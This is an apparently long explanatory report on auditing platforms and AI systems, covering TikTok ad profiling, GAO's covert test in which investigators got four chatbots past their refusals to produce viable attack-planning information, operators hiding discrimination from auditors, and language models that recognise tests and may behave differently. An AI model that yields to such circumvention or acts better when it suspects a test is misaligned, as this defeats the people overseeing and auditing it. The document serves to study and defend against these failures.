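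TikTok showed the six remaining accounts 7,095 videos, of which an AI model classified 1,346 as advertising. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on the type of advertisement in about 90% of them. The DSA's ban covers only paid advertisements, which TikTok is paid to promote. The study separates these from creator advertisements, in which an influencer or brand promotes something in an ordinary post.

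To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest. They then subtracted that topic's share of the advertisements shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests. Without this step, a topic popular with advertisers could look like profiling.

| Account | Paid ads on its topic | Paid ads on that topic, other accounts | Creator ads on its topic | Creator ads on that topic, other accounts |
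|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | 2 of 7 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 of 0 | 1 of 28 | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 2 of 21 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 86 of 509 | 154 of 240 | 12 of 326 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | 19 of 214 | 214 of 233 | 82 of 333 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | 28 of 307 | 82 of 93 | 4 of 473 |

The adult interested in fitness, for example, saw 301 paid advertisements, and 58 of them (19%) were about fitness. The share was 9% for the other two adults, so the profiling effect was about 10 percentage points.

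The researchers concluded that TikTok complied with the ban, but they had too little data to show this. The three minors saw only 28 paid advertisements between them. The researchers would have needed about 170 in each group they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for the adult interested in fitness.

One result points the other way. Three of the seven paid advertisements shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with 2 of 21 for the other minors. The study reports this difference as significant, with a probability of about 5% that chance alone would produce one so large, but the statistical test it used is unreliable for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for them, gives about 8%. One misclassified video could also change the result. The data are therefore compatible with both compliance and a breach.

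The study has better evidence that TikTok treats minors differently in paid advertising, which made up about 1% of the videos shown to minors and 11% of those shown to adults. In the beauty pair, however, the minor was shown 21 advertisements and the adult 6. The number also ranged from 6 to 301 among the adults. With only one account of each kind, the researchers could not tell how much of this variation came from age, interest or chance.

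The result for creator advertisements is much clearer. Of the 237 shown to minors, 217 (92%) matched the account's interest, and creators had labelled only 14 of them as advertising. The profiling effect was 84 to 93 percentage points, too large for classification errors to explain. The authors describe this as five to eight times stronger than the profiling in paid advertisements for adults, but that comparison changes both the user's age and the type of advertisement. The effect in creator advertisements for adults was 60 to 87 points, only somewhat smaller than for minors.

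The accounts also liked and saved every video on their topic, and TikTok's main feed is designed to show people more of what they like. The test shows that the feed does this with unlabelled advertising too, even for minors. The test does not show that TikTok picks out minors for such advertising, or that it broke the ban. KPMG could have tested compliance perfectly and still not reported this problem, because it lies outside the legal definition of an advertisement.

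Another independent test found that TikTok gave some users false reasons for its recommendations, which matters to auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations. According to research cited in *Beyond the Checkbox*, 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything came with the explanation that the user had commented on similar videos.

Sock puppets have limits even in a larger test. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) point out in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that sock puppets imitate real people less well as the number of interactions grows, and that a platform's support can make findings much more precise. A DSA auditor could combine a large test with the platform's support, for example by running a hundred accounts registered to minors and then using TikTok's internal records to find out why each paid advertisement appeared.

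### What the Commission found

The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and has since reached preliminary findings on three subjects that KPMG had left out of its first audit. In May 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that people could not properly search TikTok's public library of advertisements, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. It closed this part of the case after TikTok made binding commitments, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Preliminary findings on researchers' access to data followed in October 2025, and on addictive design in February 2026. TikTok called the findings on addictive design "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

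KPMG skipped these subjects because the Commission was investigating them. As a result, the public learned least from the audit about the areas where the Commission saw the most serious problems. Anyone could have tested the library by searching for a few advertisements they had already seen on TikTok. None of the three findings is about profiled advertising to minors, so they do not show whether TikTok complies with the ban on it.

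KPMG's analysis counted 15 Commission investigations under the DSA, most of them unfinished. The only fine in those cases came in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's advertisement library lacked essential data and was hard to access. Auditors who wait for the Commission to decide may therefore have to leave the same gap in their reports for several years.

### Data for vetted researchers

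The DSA also lets outsiders study platforms without being hired by them. Platforms must let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or elections. Solarova and her co-authors argue that this right also allows researchers to use sock puppets, even when doing so breaks a platform's terms of service. The DSA does not mention fake accounts, so a court might disagree.

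Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data. This can include records of what individual users saw and did, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, information about how it targets advertisements, and results of its experiments with new features. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that the project needs the data to study a systemic risk in the EU. A commercial auditing firm such as Eticas would therefore probably need a university to lead the application.

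Researchers apply for data through an online portal, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. For TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, that country is Ireland. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Sensitive data may be available only in a secure environment, where researchers cannot copy it.

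This access could fill the main gap in the TikTok test. Instead of 28 paid advertisements, a researcher could study many thousands shown to real minors, and why TikTok's system selected each advertisement. The Commission's rules also allow auditors to use published work by vetted researchers when assessing how platforms manage risk, so a good study could lead to a more thorough audit the following year.

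The data would still come from the platform. The Amsterdam journalists had the same problem when city officials ran their tests for them. A researcher could check some of the data by running a few sock puppets and comparing what they were shown with the platform's records for the same accounts and times. If the records leave out advertisements that the accounts received, the rest of the data is suspect too.

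## The US government's covert test of four AI chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to get four AI chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks, without telling the companies that run the chatbots. GAO investigates for Congress and usually reviews the work of government departments. Its investigators posed as ordinary customers, unlike the auditors of TikTok and Facebook, who worked with those companies' knowledge. GAO's investigators also tried to make the chatbots fail, so the test was adversarial in both senses of the word.

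The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which became public on 18 November, reports that each one took less than 12 hours to produce enough information to plan and carry out an attack. This is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

### How GAO set up the test

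Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO for a study describing how people could use commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO designed its test to find out what misuse was possible.

GAO chose the four platforms because they were the most used in April 2026, according to a survey and web traffic data. This makes sense for a first test because a fault in a popular product is accessible to the most people. But an attacker can choose a less popular chatbot with weaker safeguards, so these four may not be the worst case.

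After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, one involving a bomb and the other an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled the platforms A to D (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). GAO has not published which letter belongs to which company.

Random assignment stopped the investigators from giving a company the scenario they expected it to handle worst, but it did not make the platforms comparable. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform only once. If one had resisted, nobody could have told whether the platform, the scenario or luck was responsible. Random order allowed a comparison in the loan example because the auditor sent 500 applications for each group.

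Markus Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, describes the procedure in more detail in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). By his account, the investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as people who knew little about AI. They started with the free versions and later paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. They were to end each test as soon as the platform produced information that might be feasible, or after 24 working hours if it did not.

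### How GAO checked the results

Each of the four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards each time, using techniques that GAO describes as common but has not published.

Chatbots can confidently produce plans that would never work, so GAO checked the answers through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. Investigators also visited the places the chatbots had suggested and confirmed that materials were available. They did not build anything, and GAO acknowledges that safety concerns and lack of time kept it from verifying every step.

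The visits revealed that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked walls that would have obstructed an attacker, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story. These errors do not make the plans harmless, because an attacker could visit the sites too. GAO considered information "viable" if somebody could probably carry out a plan based on it, according to the definition Brinsa quotes, so viable information could still need correcting before use.

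On the web page for *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO writes that the prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks", but in the findings it refers to "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". The second description fits the evidence better, since GAO checked information and did not attempt an attack.

### What secrecy adds

Because GAO kept its test secret, the companies could not prepare for it. A company that knows about a test could tighten the safeguards on the testers' accounts, have staff watch those accounts, or provide a version of the product that customers do not use.

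The investigators also used the whole product as the public does, with its filters, usage limits and account monitoring. GAO wanted to know whether a customer could get dangerous information, whichever part was at fault, so it did not need to separate the model from its filters.

The covert accounts also tested the companies' monitoring. According to Brinsa, after the testing ended, one company suspended GAO's account and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO could not tell whether the deletions were deliberate or a technical error. A suspension at that stage might lead to a police inquiry or stop the chatbot from helping further, but the user would already have the information.

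Secrecy matters most when a test finds nothing, because a chatbot may pass a test the company knows about only because the company prepared for it. A failure in such a test is at least as damaging as one found in secret. Even in a covert test, the model may detect that it is being tested, but that would be a reason to doubt a clean result, not the failures GAO found.

The drawback is that the company cannot correct a misunderstanding or supply its records while the test is running. GAO dealt with this by interviewing officials from all four companies and printing their written replies in its report.

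### One failure is enough to show that a failure can happen

If a company states that its chatbot will not help anyone plan an attack, a single genuine plan from the chatbot disproves the statement, like the misplaced flight in the travel website example. This is true even if the chatbot refuses a hundred other requests. The tester needs a record of the exchange and good evidence that the answer is dangerous.

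GAO's test meets this standard on each of the four platforms. It supports the view of Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at GAO, that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". The outside test was useful because a list of each company's safeguards would not have revealed that investigators could get past all of them.

GAO's test does not show how often the chatbots fail, because the investigators made one attempt per platform and stopped when it succeeded. To calculate a failure rate, an auditor has to decide what counts as one attempt, make many attempts and divide the number of times the chatbot failed by the total. A single success is compatible with almost any rate. If only one attempt in 20 worked on a given platform, the investigators would still have had a 5% chance of succeeding on their only try.

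The four tests together are more informative. If the average chance of success across the four had been below about 47%, the chance of all four succeeding would have been less than 5% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So success was probably not rare for these investigators, provided that the result of one test did not affect the others. But the same agency ran all four, so what it learned on one platform may have helped with the next.

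This figure applies only to GAO's investigators, who posed as people with little knowledge of AI but were not beginners themselves, and who kept trying for hours. Hassan's statement that a terrorist can log on and have "a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours is therefore somewhat overstated. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The failure rate also depends on what the auditor counts. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. ChatGPT failed GAO's test as a whole, however, which is one failure in one attempt. Both figures can be correct, but the second is more relevant to public safety because an attacker can use the helpful answers no matter how many others are useless. OpenAI also judged the responses by its own policy, while GAO asked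 whether the information was enough for an attack.

Walsh described a similar disagreement. One company, which FedScoop does not name, looked at more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. Walsh accepted that this made the safeguards look good, but replied that GAO had still got the information it wanted.

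### The rule of three

A chatbot could pass many tests in a row by chance even if its true failure rate is above zero. If it has no failures in n independent tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the chatbot fails with probability p on each test, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

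(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the chance of n clean tests would be below 5%.

| Clean tests | Limit from the rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

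An auditor who runs 300 clean tests can therefore report a failure rate below 1%, but not a rate of zero. Showing that a fault is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. The rule no longer applies after a single failure, and the limit rises to about 1.6% for one failure in 300 tests.

Whether "below 1%" is good enough depends on the harm and the number of users. If 10,000 people a month ask a bank's chatbot about overdraft fees, a rate just under 1% could mean almost 100 wrong answers. The bank can correct those, but the same number of workable attack plans would be intolerable.

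### Why the rule fails when an attacker adapts

The rule assumes that the tests resemble the attempts the auditor wants to know about, and that each test has the same chance of failure regardless of how the others turn out. These assumptions roughly hold for customers asking about overdraft fees, but not for an attacker, who looks for a request that works and learns from every refusal.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in all but one of 10,000 possible wordings. An auditor who tries 300 wordings at random has a 97% chance of finding no failures, and would then correctly report a failure rate below 1%. But an attacker who discovers the one wording that works, or reads it on a forum, can succeed every time. The auditor's figure doesn't measure this risk because it applies only to wordings chosen at random.

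Even a clumsy attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can succeed by persisting. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor needs about the same number of tests to claim that the success rate is below 1%.

Brinsa reports that GAO's investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, including the US standards agency NIST, and that these failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded only once they adapted to the chatbots' answers. Had they stopped after the prewritten prompts, GAO would have reported no failures in four products that it could get past.

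Counting one attacker's whole effort as a single test gives a better measure. For example, an auditor could recruit 60 people with similar skills, give each 24 working hours, and record how many succeed and how quickly. If nobody succeeded, the rule of three would put the success rate below 5% for people of that skill with that much time. The work would take 1,440 hours, or 180 working days. Even then, the result would not apply to more skilled attackers, or to anyone once a new technique became public. The testers would also have to work separately, without sharing ideas, to keep their attempts independent.

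### Whether the chatbots made an attack easier

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. A determined person might have found it with an ordinary search engine, in which case the chatbots added little danger. GAO had no comparison group that tried the same task without AI.

GAO responds that speed is what matters, since the platforms combined existing information into workable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This is plausible, because chatbots are good at gathering and combining scattered facts, and a shorter planning period gives the police less time to notice. But GAO measured only how long planning took with the chatbots. It had no comparison group, so the "weeks or months" figure is an estimate. Speed also matters less if the hardest part of an attack is getting materials or avoiding arrest.

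Attackers have tried to use AI. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used it to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also reports that an AI company disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. These cases show that the threat is real, but they don't show how much the chatbots helped.

An auditor could measure the benefit by randomly giving half of a group of volunteers a chatbot and the other half only a search engine. Everyone would get the same task and amount of time, and experts who did not know which tool each person had used would grade the plans. With 100 people in each half, the auditor could detect a difference in success rates of roughly 14 percentage points or more. The task should be about as difficult as planning an attack but harmless, so that the study does not produce real attack plans.

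### How the companies responded

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it works to improve safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains.

Anthropic gave the most critical reply. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but wrote that it could not verify GAO's results, Mascaro reports. It also objected to comparing the models with one another, and this objection is sound because one test per platform cannot support a ranking. The objection about verification is harder to judge. GAO withheld details from the public report but shared findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News, so the disagreement may be about how much GAO shared.

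Anthropic added that it layers its safeguards because it assumes that any single one can be defeated. This is sensible, but GAO tested the layers together, and its investigators still obtained the information on all four platforms.

The companies are probably right that their safeguards have changed, since GAO published its results about seven months after the test. But that does not show that the safeguards now work. To find out, GAO or another auditor would have to repeat the test in secret, with new prompts as well as the old ones, because a company that has seen GAO's findings could block those particular requests and still answer similar ones.

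## Systems that treat auditors differently from users

A company that has seen an auditor's requests can prepare for them. Uber went further by identifying the officials who were checking on it, and Meta did so by identifying the searches that regulators ran.

### Uber's Greyball program

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. On 5 December, a city official went to a concert hall and booked four Uber rides within half an hour. All four drivers cancelled. The city did not learn why until March 2017, when the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had a program called Greyball for avoiding officials.

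According to Fortune (2017), Uber tracked how people used its app, traced credit card numbers to institutions linked to the police, and restricted the service near government offices. Officials Uber recognised saw a fake version of the app with "ghost cars" they could not book.

According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber admitted that it had tagged 17 accounts in the city, 16 of which belonged to officials. It had refused 29 ride requests in two weeks. Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017) reports that Uber promised never to do this again and that the city imposed no penalty.

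The city also wanted to know whether Uber had continued the practice after getting permission to operate in April 2015, so it compared two kinds of inspection. In one, officers hailed cars through the app, so Uber could have sent them its best drivers. In the other, they walked up to drivers waiting at the airport, whom Uber had not chosen. Drivers in the two groups failed at similar rates and for similar reasons, and the city found no suspicious pattern in passengers' complaints.

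The Portland Bureau of Transportation found no evidence of further evasion, but warned that it is hard to "prove a negative". This caution is justified, because the comparison would reveal a large difference in driver quality but would miss a few blocked rides. Other places probably had such programs too. Of 17 other agencies that answered the bureau's survey, seven had suspected one in their own area and four said they had evidence, though one agency's evidence was only anecdotal.

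### Meta and the regulators' searches

Meta's Ad Library is a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching it for scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes Meta's response.

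Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, they were finding no scams for days at a time. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the rule, though the documents do not prove that the clean-up was the reason. Meta later drew up keyword lists for other countries and added the tactic to a "general global playbook".

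Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said there was nothing misleading about removing scams. He pointed out that Meta deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions helped users, which makes this case different from Greyball. But they also made the regulators' test useless for measuring the scams its keywords missed. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators find no scams, although users see only 5% fewer. Sandeep Abraham, who used to investigate fraud at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". The regulators could have protected themselves by changing their keywords often, or by collecting advertisements from volunteers' feeds.

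On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The Commission's announcement concerns Meta's handling of scams in general and does not accuse the company of cleaning up regulators' searches.

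### How few answers an operator has to change

An operator that can recognise an auditor's queries can change some of the answers before sending them, without altering its model or building a fake app. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when the purpose is to hide discrimination.

In the loan example, the lender approved 300 of 500 men and 260 of 500 women. If it recognises the test and approves 40 more women, both approval rates are 60%. The lender has changed 4% of its 1,000 answers to the auditor and still treats its real customers as before.

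*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the minimum number of answers the operator has to change. It is (d − ε) × n, where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the auditor will accept and n is the size of the smaller group. Here, with no gap allowed, that is 0.08 × 500 = 40.

Often the lender could get away with less:

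| Audit | What the lender wants | Answers to change | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 men, 500 women | No gap | 40 | 4% |
| 500 men, 500 women | A gap of 2 points, which the auditor accepts | 30 | 3% |
| 500 men, 500 women | A gap that could be due to chance | 10 | 1% |
| 900 men, 100 women | No gap | 8 | 0.8% |

The third row is based on the confidence interval, which just includes zero when women receive ten more approvals and the gap is 6 percentage points. A system can therefore very easily fool an auditor who treats "not statistically significant" as a pass. The last row shows why both groups should be about the same size.

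The lender can treat the auditor differently only if it can tell which applications are the auditor's. This is easy if the auditor announces the test and submits every application through a special interface. It is harder if the applications arrive one at a time among thousands of real ones, although invented applicants with no credit history may stand out.

### Checking answers against what the auditor already knows

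One defence is to include cases for which the auditor already knows the right answer. The auditor collects these cases privately, sends them to the operator and counts the wrong answers. If the count is too far above what it would expect if the operator had left the model's answers unchanged, it suspects that the operator has altered some.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this works only if the auditor keeps its reference data secret. An operator that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and plausible. A public dataset is therefore a poor choice, even if it is high quality.

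Secrecy is not enough either. The researchers used photographs of celebrities and census data on employment to simulate dishonest operators, who could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups without arousing suspicion. Increasing the number of queries to as many as 5,000 solved the problem in only one of four settings, the one where the model had to judge whether a person in a photograph was smiling.

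That task is easy, so honest models make few errors and extra ones are noticeable. But suppose that in lending, honest models would disagree with the auditor's reference decisions on 100 to 200 of the 1,000 applications. The lender's 40 changes could easily leave its total disagreements within that range, especially if it picks borderline cases. The method works best for questions with clear answers, such as whether a filter removes a post that obviously breaks no rule.

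### Comparing two sources

A second defence is to get the same information in two ways, as Portland did with its airport inspections. The auditor sends its queries through the operator's audit interface, then repeats some of them through the ordinary website or app.

If the lender has changed 40 of 1,000 answers, each randomly chosen answer has a 4% chance of being one of them. Checking 75 gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one changed answer (1 − 0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.95). If the auditor suspects that the lender changed only women's results, about 37 checks of women's applications give the same chance. This assumes that the lender gives the same applicant the same answer each time and does not recognise the repeated applications. To avoid recognition, the auditor should alter details that do not affect the decision, such as the street name.

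Usually the two sources do not match so neatly. An audit interface might have a field for gender, for instance, when the public application form has only a name. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show how to allow for this:

1. The auditor estimates how often the sources would disagree if the operator were honest. For example, a rule that guesses gender from the last letter of a French first name is right about 94% of the time.
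2. It compares a sample of answers from the two sources and counts the disagreements.
3. It suspects manipulation only if there are more disagreements than guessing errors would plausibly produce.

The researchers tested this on a simulated model that strongly favoured men. To pass the audit, the operator had to reverse 32% of the model's negative answers for women. With 127 comparisons, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting this. Detecting a smaller deception would take more comparisons. The auditor also has to estimate the error rate in the first step without the operator's help, because the operator can inflate the estimate enough to hide its changes.

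An auditor could also check the system's answers against users' own records. For example, the auditor could ask 200 people who recently applied for a loan to share their application details and decision letters, then submit the same details through the audit interface. If the interface approves women whom the lender turned down, that suggests the system treats the auditor differently from real applicants. The lender made the original decisions before it knew anyone would check them, so it could not have adjusted them for the audit. The volunteers do not have to be representative, because the auditor compares the two decisions for each person. However, they must have applied recently, since a change in lending policy could otherwise explain the difference.

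A mismatch alone does not prove deception. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that researchers found large differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. A technical fault can cause such differences, as can a deliberate change. The auditor should save the evidence, then show the operator the mismatched cases and ask for an explanation.

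### Hiding the real test in a larger one

The third defence lets the operator know that an audit is taking place but not which answers count. Godinot and colleagues call this an "oblivious" audit. In the loan example, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on 10,000 applications, half from men and half from women.
2. The lender decides all 10,000 and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those decisions. The auditor can use it to detect later changes.
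3. The auditor secretly picks 1,000 applications at random and retrieves the decisions using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in a database without its owner learning which one.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 1,000 decisions. It also checks a few secret test cases whose true answers it knows from elsewhere, for instance from the lender's public website.

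The auditor learns only the 1,000 decisions it retrieves, which protects the lender's business secrets. Because the lender does not know which 1,000 the auditor retrieves, it has to close the gap across the whole set, which takes 400 changes instead of 40.

The paper's mathematical guarantee is weaker than its title suggests. The main theorem gives a number of changes that would be enough for a dishonest operator to pass with high probability, but it does not prove that fewer could never work. Still, a large random sample usually resembles the set it comes from, so a lender that made far fewer changes would usually fail.

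A more important limitation is that 400, although ten times as many as 40, is still 4% of the answers, so a secret test case is no more likely to expose a false one. Godinot and colleagues nevertheless calculate that hiding the sample often roughly doubles the chance of detection, because they assume the operator responds by hiding more. In an ordinary audit, their operator hides half the gap, just enough to pass. When it cannot see the sample, it hides the whole gap in case the sample is unfavourable. In one example, based on US data about reoffending, this raises the share of false answers from 2.8% to 5.6% and, with 50 test cases, the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. The improvement would be smaller if operators took more risks.

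The method also does badly when one group is small and the gap is slight. In a dataset of hateful posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the total, even 50 test cases gave less than a 3% chance of detection.

The cryptography itself takes little computation. Once the operator has prepared the database, retrieving an answer takes between about 1 millisecond and 3.6 seconds, depending on the database's size. The main burden is producing ten times as many answers. This matters little if software makes every decision, but it would be expensive for a lender whose employees review each application.

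An outside group like Eticas could not use this method without the operator's cooperation, but a regulator could insist on it. Even then, the lender could run a fairer model on all 10,000 applications and keep the old one for its customers. Hiding the sample does not prevent this, so the comparison with the public website is essential.

### When an auditor is on the operator's side

These defences assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some auditors secretly work for the operator. In its setting, many organisations, such as hospitals or employers, carry out the audit, and each holds some sensitive records. To protect privacy, they share only how many people in each group they tested and how many received a positive decision.

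A dishonest participant can invent its totals. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors tested how often a language model labelled comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic. The true gap between the two groups was about 23 percentage points, but adding two dishonest auditors made the model look fair.

The proposed defence divides the audit into rounds and gives every auditor the same number of queries in each round, so nobody can overwhelm the others with a huge report. Each auditor then checks how much every other auditor's totals have changed since earlier rounds. An honest auditor draws from the same records each time, so its results stay fairly stable. A dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out everyone else's, and when the others notice this, they give its reports less weight. Comparing auditors with their own past results is better than discarding unusual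 results, because a hospital with unusual patients may be honest.

In the simulation, clearly unfair models never passed with this defence, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge because a small false shift could change the verdict. The simulation assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the operator answers audit queries like any others. The method therefore protects against false reports from auditors but not against an operator that changes its answers for auditors. For an audit with a single auditor, it is more useful to check who pays them and keep the raw answers so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

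### Language models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test even if its operator did not intend it to. Test questions often look artificial, for example because they are unusually tidy or describe a dramatic situation in which the model finds both a password and a motive for misusing it. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

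The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 research in which leading models answered correctly at rates well above chance. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not have considered whether it was being tested when it wrote the original answer.

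Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, can separate test prompts from prompts in real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at the best-performing layer would pick out the test prompt over 70% of the time in all six models studied, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it, since the probe may be responding to a difference in topic or style.

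A third sign is a model writing in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model did this too often, according to a 2026 Anthropic document that the same study cites. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Larger models also seem to recognise tests more often, so the problem is likely to grow.

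### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognition matters to an auditor only if the model then acts differently. The evidence on this is mixed.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that change models' awareness of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed passages about being tested in models' reasoning, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) also altered models' awareness of tests and found effects on safety, but the size and even the direction of these effects differed between models. A 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention a test often behave more safely. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because the most dangerous-looking scenarios are both the easiest to recognise as tests and the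 ones in which models are most careful.

Other results suggest that recognising a test can have little effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested made little difference to how they behaved. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model can therefore be good at spotting tests and still behave normally in them.

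The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not necessarily contradict one another. When a model recognises a test, an auditor cannot assume either that it is hiding something or that its results are reliable. The auditor has to measure how recognising a test affects that model, for example by comparing its behaviour in obvious and realistic tests.

Even imperfect recognition could distort an audit. Suppose a model recognises 70% of tests and mistakes 30% of real requests for tests. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. The auditor would measure a failure rate of 3%, while real users would experience 7%. The rule of three would also be misleading here, because the upper limit it gives applies to the failure rate in tests.

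### Making tests look like real use

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real usage data. A developer takes conversations it has permission to use, removes personal details, cuts each off before the old model's last reply and has the new model continue. The prompts then contain the spelling mistakes, changes of subject and half-explained requests that invented tests usually lack.

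This works less well for rare dangers, because few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to do serious harm. It is also harder for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, because the developer has to simulate the tools' responses, and an implausible file or email address may reveal the test. Outside auditors seldom have access to user conversations. They could ask volunteers to donate some or ask the developer for a sample, but they would again have to trust the developer's selection.

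Researchers with white-box access can also try adjusting a model's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. They knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour themselves, so an auditor could not be as confident with an unfamiliar model.

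### Choosing between announced and covert tests

The two problems need different precautions, because an operator looks for the auditor while a model reacts to the prompt:

| Kind of test | Can the operator change the answers? | Can the model recognise the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, through a special interface | Easily | Yes, if the prompts or instructions look artificial |
| Announced, through the ordinary product | If it can identify the auditor's accounts | Yes, if the prompts look artificial |
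| Covert, through the ordinary product | Only if it discovers the test | Yes, if the prompts look artificial |

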